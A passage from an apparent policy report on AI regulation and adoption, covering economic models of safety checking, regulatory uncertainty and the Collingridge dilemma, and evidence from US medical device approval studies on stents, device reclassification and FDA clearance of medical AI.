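| Always adopt | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Check every round | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Relax after three safe rounds | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Give up after three unsafe rounds | 3.50 | −0.32 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer earns 3.90 with users who never check, while a safe one earns 3.50, so the small penalty does not deter unsafe development. A user who checks leaves after one unsafe round, which cuts the unsafe developer's average to 0.39. If everyone is willing to adopt at first, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones once about 11% of users check.

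Users who check protect everybody else but bear the cost themselves. While developers behave well, a user does better by not checking, so the number of checkers can fall until unsafe products become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues simulated this with users and developers who copied whichever strategies were doing well. When the cost of checking was low, all developers became safe. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers turned unsafe, and users then abandoned the technology. Safety held up better when users and developers learned from their own experience, but it still collapsed once the cost reached 2.

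A rule can help by making checks easier, for instance through standard documentation and independent audits, or by raising the penalty above 0.5, so that developers do better by making safe products even if nobody checks. Bashir and colleagues recommend both. Their penalty applies to every unsafe product that someone adopts, but no real regulator could catch them all. A regulator that caught a tenth of them would need a penalty above 5 to have the same effect.

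The model supports enforcement more clearly than early rules, because the penalty could just as well be damages that a court awards after harm occurs. It also assumes that users who check an unsafe product always recognise it as unsafe, which clinicians using the sepsis alert could not do.

### Whether the market can supply the same information

Critics can accept that buyers lack information and still ask why the state should provide it. Akerlof himself lists private remedies such as guarantees, brand names and hotel or restaurant chains.

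A brand protects buyers who notice poor quality and can switch suppliers. Epic's brand did not protect hospitals from its sepsis alert, although Epic is one of the largest suppliers of hospital record systems. Brands also favour established firms, as critics say regulation does. Akerlof warns that private remedies such as brands can concentrate power.

Guarantees move the risk to the seller, who then has a reason to test the product before offering one. But a guarantee is of little use if the seller is too small to pay or if nobody can prove that the tool caused the harm. It may also compensate the hospital that signed the contract rather than the patient whose tumour was missed.

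Private certification is a more serious alternative. A certifier as accurate as the careful review in the example would raise the value of a certified tool to the same +6.3, and good developers would willingly pay for the label. Once buyers distrusted unlabelled tools, other developers would have to seek the label too. A problem arises when developers choose and pay the certifier and buyers cannot tell a strict certifier from a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate them, and many of the securities that received top ratings later failed. The Commission considered a voluntary label for AI in 2021 but preferred mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest.

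Insurers have a strong motive to find out which tools are dangerous, because they pay for errors. However, they need a record of past claims to set a premium, and a new tool has none. They can also face a lemons problem. Akerlof describes how older Americans in the 1950s struggled to buy medical insurance at any price, because each rise in premiums drove away healthier applicants and left sicker ones. Similarly, developers who know their tools are risky would be the keenest to insure them. An insurer could demand tests before offering cover, but it would still have little reason to care about errors that never lead to a claim.

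User reviews work for faults that users can see. The radiologists who lost confidence in a tool after seeing its false positives could have warned other hospitals. Missed tumours are harder to spot because they may come to light only years later, when the developer may already have updated the software. A proper independent study would find them sooner, but each hospital has a reason to wait for another to pay for it, since all of them would share the benefit.

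A large buyer can avoid many of these problems by refusing untested products, as the NHS did when it set conditions for suppliers. This doesn't require a general ban, but it does little for a small clinic with no bargaining power.

A law could also require tests without forbidding sales. If the main benefit of regulation is information, developers could be made to test their tools and publish the results, with buyers left to decide. Carpenter suggests a similar system for financial products, in which firms would register a product and start selling it while the regulator watched for problems. Allowing sales without approval would avoid much of the delay that critics object to. But it would also leave bad tools on sale to hospitals that ignore the test results, and their patients have no say in which software reads their scans. The case for forbidding unapproved tools is therefore stronger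 for hospital software than for tools whose buyers bear the risk themselves.

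## The case that clarity and timing matter more than strictness

Some think critics and defenders of early rules are wrong to argue mostly about how strict the rules should be. Heng, in *Moving Beyond the Regulation/Deregulation Trap*, writes that innovation often depends on "clear and predictable regulatory frameworks" rather than on an absence of rules. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen go further in their April 2026 review for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and say regulatory uncertainty disrupts innovation far more than regulation itself does.

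Regulatory uncertainty is doubt about what a rule will say, when it will apply or how officials will enforce it. A developer facing a strict but settled rule can work out the cost of compliance and decide whether a product is still worth making. While the rule is unsettled, it often makes sense for the developer to wait.

People who hold this third view also care about timing, because they think the right degree of strictness changes as knowledge grows. A rule that suits a new tool may be wrong five years later. But updating rules can conflict with the demand for clarity, because a rule that keeps changing is hard to predict.

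### The value of waiting

Suppose a firm can invest 100 in an AI tool, and the government will settle the rules in a year. The tool will be worth 150 under a mild rule and 60 under a strict one, and each is equally likely. If the firm invests now, its expected gain is 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 5. If it waits, it will invest only under the mild rule, for a gain of 50. Since the mild rule has a 50% chance, the expected gain from waiting is 25 next year, or about 22.7 today at a discount rate of 10%. The firm therefore waits, although investing now would be profitable on average.

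If the government settled the rule today and the tool were certain to be worth 105, the firm would gain 5 by investing now and about 4.5 by waiting, so it would invest now. The tool's average value is also 105 when the rule is unsettled, so the firm's decision changes only because the uncertainty is gone.

Economists call this reasoning real-option theory, because a firm that waits keeps the option to invest later. It applies only if the firm can't get its money back. A clinic that rents software by the month has little reason to wait for the rules, unless installation is expensive. A firm also has less reason to wait if a rival might launch first, or if the tool is very profitable. If the tool were worth 185 or 95, the firm would gain 40 on average by investing now and about 38.6 by waiting, so it would invest now. Uncertainty, like fixed costs, mainly holds back products that were barely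 worth making.

### The evidence on uncertainty

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen consider the evidence on regulation itself mixed, but call the harm from uncertainty one of the most consistent findings. They think small firms suffer most, because large ones can more easily delay or change their plans. Their examples include medical technology, where US approval takes about a third longer for the first device of a new type than for later ones.

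Another is nanomedicine, the use of extremely small engineered particles in drugs and devices. In June 2007 the FDA reported that its existing rules could handle such products. But it indicated that the rules might change and promised guidance, the first draft of which it did not publish until June 2011. Kwon, Youtie and colleagues (2022), in *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process?*, looked for signs that firms had held back in the meantime. They counted how often US patents cited 41,321 research papers on drug delivery with nanomaterials, and compared this with citations to 2,705 papers on synthetic biology, which the FDA's report did not cover.

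Patent citations to the nanomedicine papers did fall in comparison, mainly for papers on emerging topics, but only for those published from 2010 or 2011 onwards, depending on the measure. Most patents that cite a 2011 paper would have come after the draft guidance, when firms faced less uncertainty. Slow research might explain the late drop, since a project that a firm cancelled in 2009 could otherwise have led to patents several years later. But the number of nanomedicine patents worldwide did not decline after 2007, so firms do not seem to have abandoned the field.

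Kwon and colleagues also counted applications for FDA premarket approval that mentioned "nano". They found three in the year before the draft guidance and 15 in the year after, while the total number of applications hardly changed. These numbers are tiny, and some firms may have begun to mention nanomaterials only in response to the guidance. Kwon and colleagues do not conclude that the uncertainty harmed the public, because protecting patients' health may have required the delay.

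The nanomedicine study includes no strict rule, so it can't show whether uncertainty does more damage than strictness. *What Affects Innovation More* (Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to a direct comparison, using patents from 43 countries between 1976 and 2010. The number of patents, their citations and their originality fell by between 1.8% and 3.5% in the year after a national election, but which party was in power made no difference on average. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about policy matters more for innovation than the policy itself.

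They use "policy", though, to mean whether a government belongs to the left, the centre or the right. A government of any of these kinds may regulate medical devices strictly, so their result is not about strictness. The fall after elections also looks small beside the effect of the 1962 drug amendments, which roughly doubled the research cost of a new American drug. The two figures measure different things, but they give little reason to think that uncertainty is a much larger problem than strictness.

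Some studies find that uncertainty increases innovation. Atanassov, Julio and Leng (2024), in *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*, found that American firms did more research when an election for state governor was closely contested. Their 2015 draft put the increase in election years at 4.6%. Yet *Political Uncertainty and Investment* reports that firms' investment fell by 5% before elections for governor, and by up to 15% among the firms most exposed to politics.

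Both results make sense if research is a cheap way to keep an option open. Suppose the firm in the example must spend 10 on a prototype this year to be able to invest next year. While the rule is unsettled, that opportunity is worth 22.7, more than the prototype costs. If the tool's value were settled at 105, the opportunity would be worth only about 4.5, and the firm would not build the prototype. Uncertainty may therefore lead to more prototypes but fewer finished tools. That would hurt adoption, because installing software in a hospital is more like investment than research.

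Investment can also move elsewhere. In a study described by the American Economic Association, Falk and Shelton found that businesses invested less in their own state in years when it elected a governor, and more in neighbouring states. Investment at home did not significantly recover afterwards, although it should have if firms had only been waiting. Because some investment moved to other states, a study of one state would overstate the national loss.

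Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen also cite evidence that uncertainty about monetary policy makes firms less willing to take risks. Luo (2025) found this among Chinese firms, but Li and Shen (2025) found the opposite in the same country. Evidence about monetary policy is in any case only weakly relevant to AI rules. Liang, Lee and Zhu, in *Bright side of being uncertain*, find that moderate uncertainty about economic policy promotes innovation and that only greater uncertainty reduces it.

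Uncertainty can clearly delay large, irreversible investments. The evidence that it does more damage than strict rules is much weaker, and none of these studies measured how much people used AI.

### Acting before the harms are known

Governments can wait too, but they may lose the chance to act. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to steer, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city could have restricted cars easily in 1900, when few people could have foreseen the traffic and pollution. By 1960 restricting them was much harder, because the city's homes, shops and jobs had spread out along the roads.

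Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how quickly a society should adopt a technology in this position. Each sector of their economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A disaster would arrive at an unpredictable time, and some sectors that had switched could not go back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of language models even after discovering that pupils learned less with them.

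A sector should switch when its immediate gain is larger than the expected loss:

G > μ × λ × η × L

Here G is the extra output per year, μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is. η is the probability that the sector could not switch back, and L is the sector's lasting loss if it could not. Every year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors pass the test, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

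In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and if it is, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half the sectors that have adopted it would be stuck with it. The damage in each sector would be between one and five times its output. Output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and either 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points faster with the new one. With these figures, their formula gives the following shares of sectors that should have switched.

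| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is harmful | Sectors using it, 0.6 points faster | Sectors using it, 1.8 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Full adoption takes a little over 40 years in one case and almost 60 in the other. The better technology should eventually spread more slowly, but only if its damage would exceed the value of what it produces. That damage would grow along with its capabilities, and a delay of a few years sacrifices little compared with the long-run benefits. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

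The long delay also depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, the expected loss would disappear, and society should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. A scan-reading tool that a hospital can switch off is close to this case. The delay of 40 to 60 years therefore can't be generalized to all AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how little anyone knows about the true parameter values.

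In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms pay for only part of the damage a new technology causes, so they adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use at different rates in different sectors, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. They see a similar approach in the AI Act's risk categories, and say such rules need updating as AI becomes more capable and society learns more. Updating the rules may not mean relaxing them, because the ideal tax in the model eventually falls to zero only if confidence in the technology's safety grows faster than its capabilities.

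### Learning with and without use

The two sides disagree about whether society learns about the harm faster when more people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the speed is the same however many people use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning through use.

In a two-year example based on Gans's model, a technology brings benefits of 100 a year. There is a 40% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 300 a year. A year's use is therefore worth 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −20 on average. But if the government knew by the second year whether the technology was harmful, it could allow the technology only if it was safe. That 60% chance of gaining 100 in the second year is worth about 54.5 today. The table gives the total value over both years, assuming that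 one year is enough to reveal any harm.

| | Everyone adopts now | Everyone waits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm; use is reversible | 34.5 | 0 |
| Tests reveal harm; use is reversible | 34.5 | 54.5 |
| Only use reveals harm; use is irreversible | −38.2 | 0 |
| Tests reveal harm; use is irreversible | −38.2 | 54.5 |

Waiting is better if tests can reveal the harm. If only use can reveal it, the government learns nothing by waiting a year and should accept a loss of 20 in the first year to find out, provided it can stop afterwards. Gans adds that when a government expects slightly more harm than benefit, it may even do best to partially adopt an irreversible technology to learn about it.

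Gans assumes that the chance of spotting harm rises in proportion to use, which probably overstates how informative wide adoption is. If use in 5% of hospitals were enough to reveal the harm, the first-year loss would be 1 instead of 20, and the total value would be about 53.5, almost as good as waiting for a perfect test. Those hospitals would also need to measure the results, since hundreds of hospitals used the sepsis alert without discovering how often it failed.

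Gans thinks lab learning works well for drugs and physical products but less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI. A developer can test scan-reading software on thousands of old scans before any hospital buys it, but those tests can't show whether radiologists will read scans less carefully after two years of relying on it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use in a few sectors might help people learn, and leave the question to future work. Their argument and Gans's both support limited, closely measured use of such software, as in the Swedish screening trial.

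Gans also has a partial answer to Collingridge. Governments could fund alternative designs while one dominates the market, so that a replacement is available if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped early reactor choices more than safety or efficiency did.

### Clear rules, bad rules and changing rules

Firms face uncertainty even without an AI law. A hospital still can't know how a court would rule if its AI missed a tumour, or what a legislature will do next year. Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability, although firms may have been reacting more to the prospect of heavier liability than to uncertainty. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen think President Trump's order against state AI laws may discourage innovation by adding to the uncertainty.

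Clarity increases investment only if the settled rule leaves the tool worth more than it costs. If the government in the investment example settled on the strict rule today, the tool would be worth 60 and the firm would never build it. While the rule is unsettled, there is at least a 50% chance that the firm will invest next year. Rogers found that lighter rules led to more new technology in established types of device. Firms already knew the old requirements well, so this finding also counts against the third view.

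An example from the NHS supports the view better. Five hospitals asked for different paperwork before installing the same spinal-fracture software. A shared set of forms could have saved time without weakening patient protections.

Kwon and colleagues point out that revising rules as knowledge grows has a drawback. They cite a study of 300 organisations subject to Australia's clean energy law, which found that the law's flexibility led firms to favour short-term investments over long-term ones. When the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, it gave firms more time but also a reason to doubt the new dates.

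A government can limit this problem by announcing when it will review a rule and what evidence would change it. Firms still would not know what the evidence will show, but they would have to guess less about the regulator's intentions. The government could also promise that products launched under the old rule may keep following it for several years. If guaranteed the mild rule, the firm in the example would have a tool worth 150 and would invest at once. But if the government later chose the strict rule because the tool was harming patients, its promise would keep that tool in hospitals.

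## Medical device approval before AI

The history of American medical devices offers some support to critics of early regulation, to its defenders, and to people who stress clear rules. Congress gave the FDA broad powers over devices in 1976, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield injured several thousand women. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, find that demanding trials made doctors more willing to use new heart devices. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, finds that the first device of its kind waits months longer for approval than later ones. Rogers finds that lighter rules led to more inventions and, for simple devices, lower prices and apparently fewer injuries.

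### Device classes and the 510(k) route

The FDA puts every type of device into one of three classes. The costs below come from a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young firms, which may have had reason to overstate them.

| Class | Examples | Share of device types | Usual route to market | Average cost of FDA requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressors, hospital beds | 41% | Registration; the FDA exempts about 90% from review | Not surveyed |
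| II (moderate risk) | Infusion pumps, digital mammography machines | 56% | 510(k) clearance | $24 million |
| III (high risk) | Coronary stents | 2% | Premarket approval | $75 million |

For 510(k) clearance, a firm must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study are usually enough. If the firm fails, it has to seek premarket approval, which generally requires clinical trials. The 510(k) route is weak because the older device may not be very good either. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, judged the route insufficient to assure safety.

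Substantially new devices start in Class III because nobody knows their risks yet. But since 1997, firms have been able to ask for a lower class immediately. The FDA can also move a whole type of device to a lower class later, which is called reclassification.

Europe was more lenient than the FDA with high-risk devices. Under a 1993 directive, a manufacturer could choose among dozens of private certifiers. These checked that a device was safe and performed as intended, but did not require the large trials of effectiveness that the FDA did. The EU tightened its rules in 2017, after the period that Grennan and Town studied.

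### What doctors learned from stent trials

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery in the heart. Grennan and Town studied monthly figures on stent use at 372 American and 416 European hospitals from 2004 to 2013. Doctors could choose among 39 stents on average in Europe and 11 in the United States. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States ten months later than in Europe. By then their makers had typically tested them on about 1,300 patients. Only a fifth of the stents entering the European market had a published trial, usually with about 280 patients.

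Comparing the American and European markets directly would mix the effect of testing with differences in prices and medical practice. Grennan and Town therefore compare stents within Europe. Some were on sale there while they went through American trials, and European cardiologists heard the results at conferences. Others had met the same European requirements but never entered an American trial. If doctors learn from trials, their use of the two groups of stents should change differently after launch.

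Grennan and Town compared the number of patients who received each stent with the number who received none. Over two years, this ratio rose about 2.7-fold for stents in American trials and 1.6-fold for stents not in those trials. Fluctuations around each stent's average shrank by more than half for stents in trials and by about 15% for the rest. But both differences between the groups are imprecise enough that chance could explain them, so the argument depends on its supporting checks.

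Firms had chosen which stents to put through American trials, and those stents were more popular from the start. However, their use fluctuated about as much at launch as that of the other stents, which suggests that doctors had as much to learn about one group as the other. The pattern also held when Grennan and Town compared only stents with similar early use. As a further check, they looked at the balloons doctors use to widen arteries, for which American and European rules were similar. Doctors' use of balloons showed no sign of learning in either region.

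Trials could also reduce use. Johnson & Johnson bought a promising stent called CoStar before its main American trial, which showed that it was less effective than existing stents. The company had evidently not known how good the stent was. CoStar's share of the European market collapsed after the trial. European doctors' trust in CoStar also passed the causal test for warranted trust, since it fell when they learned the stent was worse than they had thought.

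To estimate how much doctors learned, Grennan and Town add up evidence as precision, which is one divided by the variance (σ²) of doctors' beliefs about a stent's quality. Their estimates come to roughly this, where T is the number of months in an American trial:

1/σ² = 10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6 × T

The 10.4 represents what doctors know before any test, based on the general range of stent quality. European tests add 18.8, about as much as a year of American trials. A month of ordinary use is estimated to add nothing, although the margin of error allows for as much as a little over a quarter of a month of trials. Hospitals had no system that linked the stent a patient received to the patient's later health. A cardiologist whose patient came back with a blocked artery could hardly tell from one case whether the stent had caused it.

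In the model, doctors value a stent at its expected quality minus an uncertainty penalty proportional to σ². European tests remove nearly two-thirds of the original penalty. A year of American trials removes another 14%, and a second year only 6%. The table shows how these reductions would affect the market if prices and the range of stents stayed the same. Its percentages refer to patients who had the X-ray examination that precedes a stent.

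| Testing | Uncertainty (σ) | Patients who receive a stent | Average loss per procedure from overrating a stent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 0.19 | 24.0% | $560 |
| Plus 12 months of American trials | 0.14 | 27.9% | $348 |
| Plus 24 months of American trials | 0.12 | 29.7% | $252 |

Without any testing, the market would shrink by about half. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Grennan and Town (2015) said that it "would virtually fail". Both claims are extrapolations, because every stent in the data had passed at least the European tests. The other main results also changed between the two versions.

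| | 2015 working paper | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Best length of trials beyond European requirements | At least 7 months | 16–17 months |
| Gain to Europe from more testing | 20% | 4–6% |
| Largest gain from monitoring stents after sale | 24% | 18% |

The gains are in total surplus, the combined benefit to patients and firms after costs. The gain falls from 4–6% to 1–3% once Grennan and Town account for what European doctors already learned from American trials. If the United States had cut its testing to the European level, European doctors would have learned less from those trials, and Europe's surplus would have dropped by 6.4%.

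This is good evidence that compulsory tests can increase adoption, as the theory of approval and confidence predicts. It is weaker evidence for forbidding sales until the tests are finished, because European doctors could use these stents during the trials and benefited from the results without an FDA veto. Still, the firms might not have run such large trials if they could have sold the stents in America without them.

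Grennan and Town also take the supply of inventions as given, so they cannot count stents that nobody developed because approval took too long. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 model of this loss. A device's patent term keeps running during assessment, and European law gives makers no extra protection to compensate. In the model, three more years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13%. That figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but it shows how a rule could be good for existing stents yet discourage the development of new ones.

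### Why the first device waits longest

Stern studied FDA approvals of new types of device from 1977 to 2007. The first device of each type spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process than the second, which implies approval times of about 28 and 21 months. Stern estimates that the extra delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

Earlier research on drugs had found that the first product has an advantage in approval. Stern noted in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* that drugs are much more alike than devices and have a longer history of regulation. In an online discussion hosted by IGERT, an American graduate training programme, Stern added that approval delays shorten the time a device pioneer has the market to itself. A rival can let the pioneer go first and follow more quickly.

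The delay probably arose because neither the firm nor the FDA's reviewers knew what the application should contain or how to judge the results. Reviewers' difficulty understanding new technology is a less likely cause, because Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel a device was. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that after the FDA published guidance on nine types of device, later applicants won approval about 40% faster, saving 6.1 months.

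Nine is a small number, and the FDA may publish guidance only once it understands a device well, so its experience could explain part of the time saved. Even so, this evidence supports the third view better than the election studies do, because guidance can save time without dropping a requirement. It does not show that clarity matters more than strictness, because the first follower still waited about 21 months, three times the pioneer's extra delay.

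Delay also affects which firms enter a market first. The share of financially constrained firms was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Stern's data cover only approved devices, so they can't show how many small firms gave up before approval or never applied.

### What happened when the FDA lightened its rules

Rogers studied established device types that the FDA moved to a lower class. The agency moved twelve from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses. It moved many others, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998. Rogers used difference-in-differences to compare them with similar devices that stayed in the same class.

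The FDA took about ten years to announce its decision on contact lenses because much of the evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications. Firms could hardly have planned their research around such a date, which makes this comparison more credible. Patent trends for the affected devices also did not differ from those for the comparison devices beforehand.

After devices moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140–315%, depending on the measure and the comparison group. Small firms increased their patenting most. New submissions rose by about 850% among firms with the least experience with FDA review and by about 50% among those with the most.

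These percentages look less dramatic given the small starting numbers. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* reports that, in an earlier version of the study, a typical device type started with about eight patent filings a year and no more than one submission. In the current version, the entry of firms new to the FDA rose by 600%, from about one new firm every 14 years to one every two years. That is a real change for a small market, but the number of new firms is still small.

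The move from Class II to Class I had smaller effects. The number of new entrants, meaning firms that filed their first patent for a type of device, rose by 72%. Most Class I devices need no submission, so the FDA has no comparable record of when they reach the market. Some of these firms may never have sold anything.

Rogers also reports a 32% fall in the price of outpatient procedures that use the deregulated devices. The underlying estimate is 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, or a fall of about 27%. It uses 15 device types that a language model linked to procedures. When human coders made the links, the fall was about 13%. Prices probably fell, but by an uncertain amount. Prices hardly changed after the move from Class III to Class II.

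### Were the deregulated devices safer?

The study's safety results are its most surprising and the hardest to interpret. Serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, fell after devices moved to Class I. Rogers estimates that hospital admissions were 61–71% lower than they would have been without the change.

Before the change, however, the average device type had only 0.14 reported admissions a year, and the estimated reduction in the preferred comparison is 1.77 a year. Because a count cannot fall below zero, the estimate must mean that reports rose much more for the comparison devices than for the deregulated ones.

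Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, suggests that changes in reporting could have produced an apparent safety gain if the new reports covered some types of device better than others. The FDA's database of adverse events began including reports from hospitals and other facilities in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, while many of the devices were losing their review requirement. Similar trends beforehand don't offer much reassurance, because both groups start so close to zero.

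Rogers has since checked whether changes in use explain the result. Events per procedure also fell for the 15 device types linked to procedures, so the result is unlikely to be simply due to doctors using the devices less. The check does not address the problem with the database.

For devices that moved from Class III to II, the preferred comparison shows about three more hospital admissions a year, from a baseline of 0.25. The other comparisons give similar estimates, but they are too uncertain to rule out chance. Some of the increase may come from greater use, since more products were on sale, but too few of these devices have matching insurance records to tell.

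### Liability as a substitute for review

Rogers explains the safety gain in Class I mainly through liability. In the 1990s, many courts rejected injury claims over Class II devices because the FDA had cleared them. Rogers's slides list such cases even for latex gloves and tampons. When the FDA stopped reviewing a device, its manufacturer lost this defence and faced a greater risk of liability for injuries. Manufacturers of Class III devices with premarket approval still have strong protection, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2008.

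If this is right, safety should improve most at large firms, because small firms can escape large claims through bankruptcy. Consistent with this, Rogers finds that the chance of filing a patent that mentioned safety rose by more than 150% at the largest firms and by less at smaller ones. Serious events also fell less at small firms.

In 2015 the FDA deregulated another 66 types of device whose makers were already open to lawsuits. Rogers found no improvement in safety this time, as the liability explanation predicts. Fiedler's explanation also predicts this, because the database was not taking in new kinds of report as it had in the 1990s. According to the slides, courts generally stopped protecting makers of Class II devices from lawsuits after 1996. Devices that stayed in Class II would then have lost that protection at about the same time as deregulated devices, so comparing the two groups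 can't cleanly isolate the effect of liability. The difference between large and small firms is better evidence of that effect.

Product liability can cost a device maker up to 3.8% of its revenue, and it can also deter innovation. Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants found the 35% fall in patents that Gans cites. Lawsuits over failed implants had alarmed the companies that supplied the plastics. Implants were a tiny part of these suppliers' business but a large legal risk, so some stopped selling to implant makers. The threat of damages held back new implants in general, including safe ones.

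Rogers' slides fit this finding. The 2015 deregulation, which left liability unchanged, had larger effects on innovation and entry than the 1996 deregulation, which appears to have increased liability. Deregulation therefore brings less innovation when liability replaces review.

### The age of a device

Rogers' other explanation is that device types mature. While a type of device is new, its makers do not know all the ways it can fail, and premarket tests can reveal some of them. Decades later, engineers understand the usual failures and have written standards to prevent them, so another trial adds little.

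To test this, Rogers dated each device type from its earliest clinical study, patent or FDA submission and compared its age with the change in safety after reclassification. Rogers estimates that, on average, moving a type from Class III to II raised the share of adverse events that were serious if the type was younger than about 30 years, and lowered it if the type was older. For moves from Class II to I, the threshold was about 63 years. More than 80% of current Class III types are over 30 years old, and a quarter of Class II types are over 63.

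These ages are too uncertain to write into law. They come from fitting a straight line, and when Rogers used the number of serious events instead of their share, the relationship with age was weaker and could be due to chance. The FDA had also picked devices that seemed suitable for lighter rules, but an old type of heart implant can still kill people when it fails. Fiedler doubts that the Class III results apply to the rest of the class, since the devices that moved down had very different profiles.

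### Fitting the results together

Differences in the devices' age and risk explain much of the disagreement. Stents are high-risk products that first reached the American market in 1994, so they had been sold there for 10 to 19 years during the study. Their design was still changing, and stents of the same general type varied widely in quality. Rogers studied established devices at the safer end of their class. His results don't suggest that the FDA should have dropped its stent trials.

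Grennan and Town's model predicts something like Rogers' maturity effect. If doctors had been half as uncertain about new stents, the best trial would have been at most a month longer than Europe required and would have brought almost no gain. Doctors should become less uncertain as a type of device matures, so the case for heavy testing should weaken too.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Grennan and Town measure use and its benefits but leave out inventions that never happened. Rogers measures patents, entry and prices, but says little about whether more patients got a device that helped them. Stern measures how long approval takes and which firms go first. A single strict rule could reduce invention, lengthen the pioneer's wait and widen use of the products that pass. None of the studies combines these effects, so they can't settle whether strict approval increases useful adoption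 overall.

### Software that changes after sale

Scan-reading software resembles both stents and mature devices in some ways. Radiologists have used programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms since the 1990s, but current AI works differently and may fail differently, so dating it from then would make it look more mature than it is. A new tool is also more like a new stent in that buyers struggle to tell one product from another, as the NHS selection panels did.

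Software updates prolong the uncertainty. A stent stays the same after its trial, so the evidence about it stays relevant. Suppose a software tool had as much evidence behind it as a stent has after European tests and a year of American trials, with σ at 0.14. If a major update made half of that evidence irrelevant, σ would return to about 0.18, almost exactly where it stood before the American trial. A small correction to the screen layout would leave σ unchanged. The relevant age of a tool is therefore the time since its last substantial change, which for some software may be a few months.

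But a hospital can switch off software more easily than a surgeon can remove a stent. Software can also record every result, which the hospital could compare with later diagnoses. Grennan and Town estimate that if monitoring after sale were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, regulators would have no reason to require trials beyond the European minimum. For stents, the gain would be worth about $576 million a year in the United States. Monitoring looks cheaper for software than for stents, but it helps only if hospitals do it, and most did not monitor the sepsis alert.

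Guidance could help developers as it helped the device firms in Stern's study. Stern distinguishes uncertainty about a technology from uncertainty about what an application must contain, and *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* applies this distinction to medical software in Europe. It finds that lack of knowledge can keep firms, especially start-ups, out of the market. For software that changes, useful guidance would have to cover both the first approval and which later updates need new tests.

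Liability is a less promising substitute here, for the same reasons that a developer's guarantee may be worth little. Rogers suggests requiring small device firms to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the firms' safety. But a new AI tool has no claims history that insurers could use to set a premium.

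## What FDA clearance of medical AI shows about quality and use

The FDA approved its first AI device, a program that rechecked smear tests for cervical cancer, in 1995. AI devices have gone through the same kinds of review as other medical devices ever since, so their record is relevant to the dispute over early rules. If clearance is poor evidence that a device helps patients, any trust based on clearance is unwarranted. If hospitals leave cleared devices unused, something besides premarket review is probably limiting their use.

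### The growth in authorisations

*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025. About three quarters were in radiology. About 96% came through 510(k) clearance, which requires equivalence to an older device but not proof of benefit. Another 17 came through premarket approval and 37 through the De Novo route, which lets a new type of device with low or moderate risk avoid Class III.

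The latest version of the FDA's list of AI medical devices, from 4 September 2026, has 1,614 entries. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, breaks them down by date of decision.

| Period | New authorisations | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 42 |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 232 |
| 2020–2022 | 405 | 637 |
| 2023 | 226 | 863 |
| 2024 | 235 | 1,098 |
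| 2025 | 335 | 1,433 |
| 2026, to 29 June | 181 | 1,614 |

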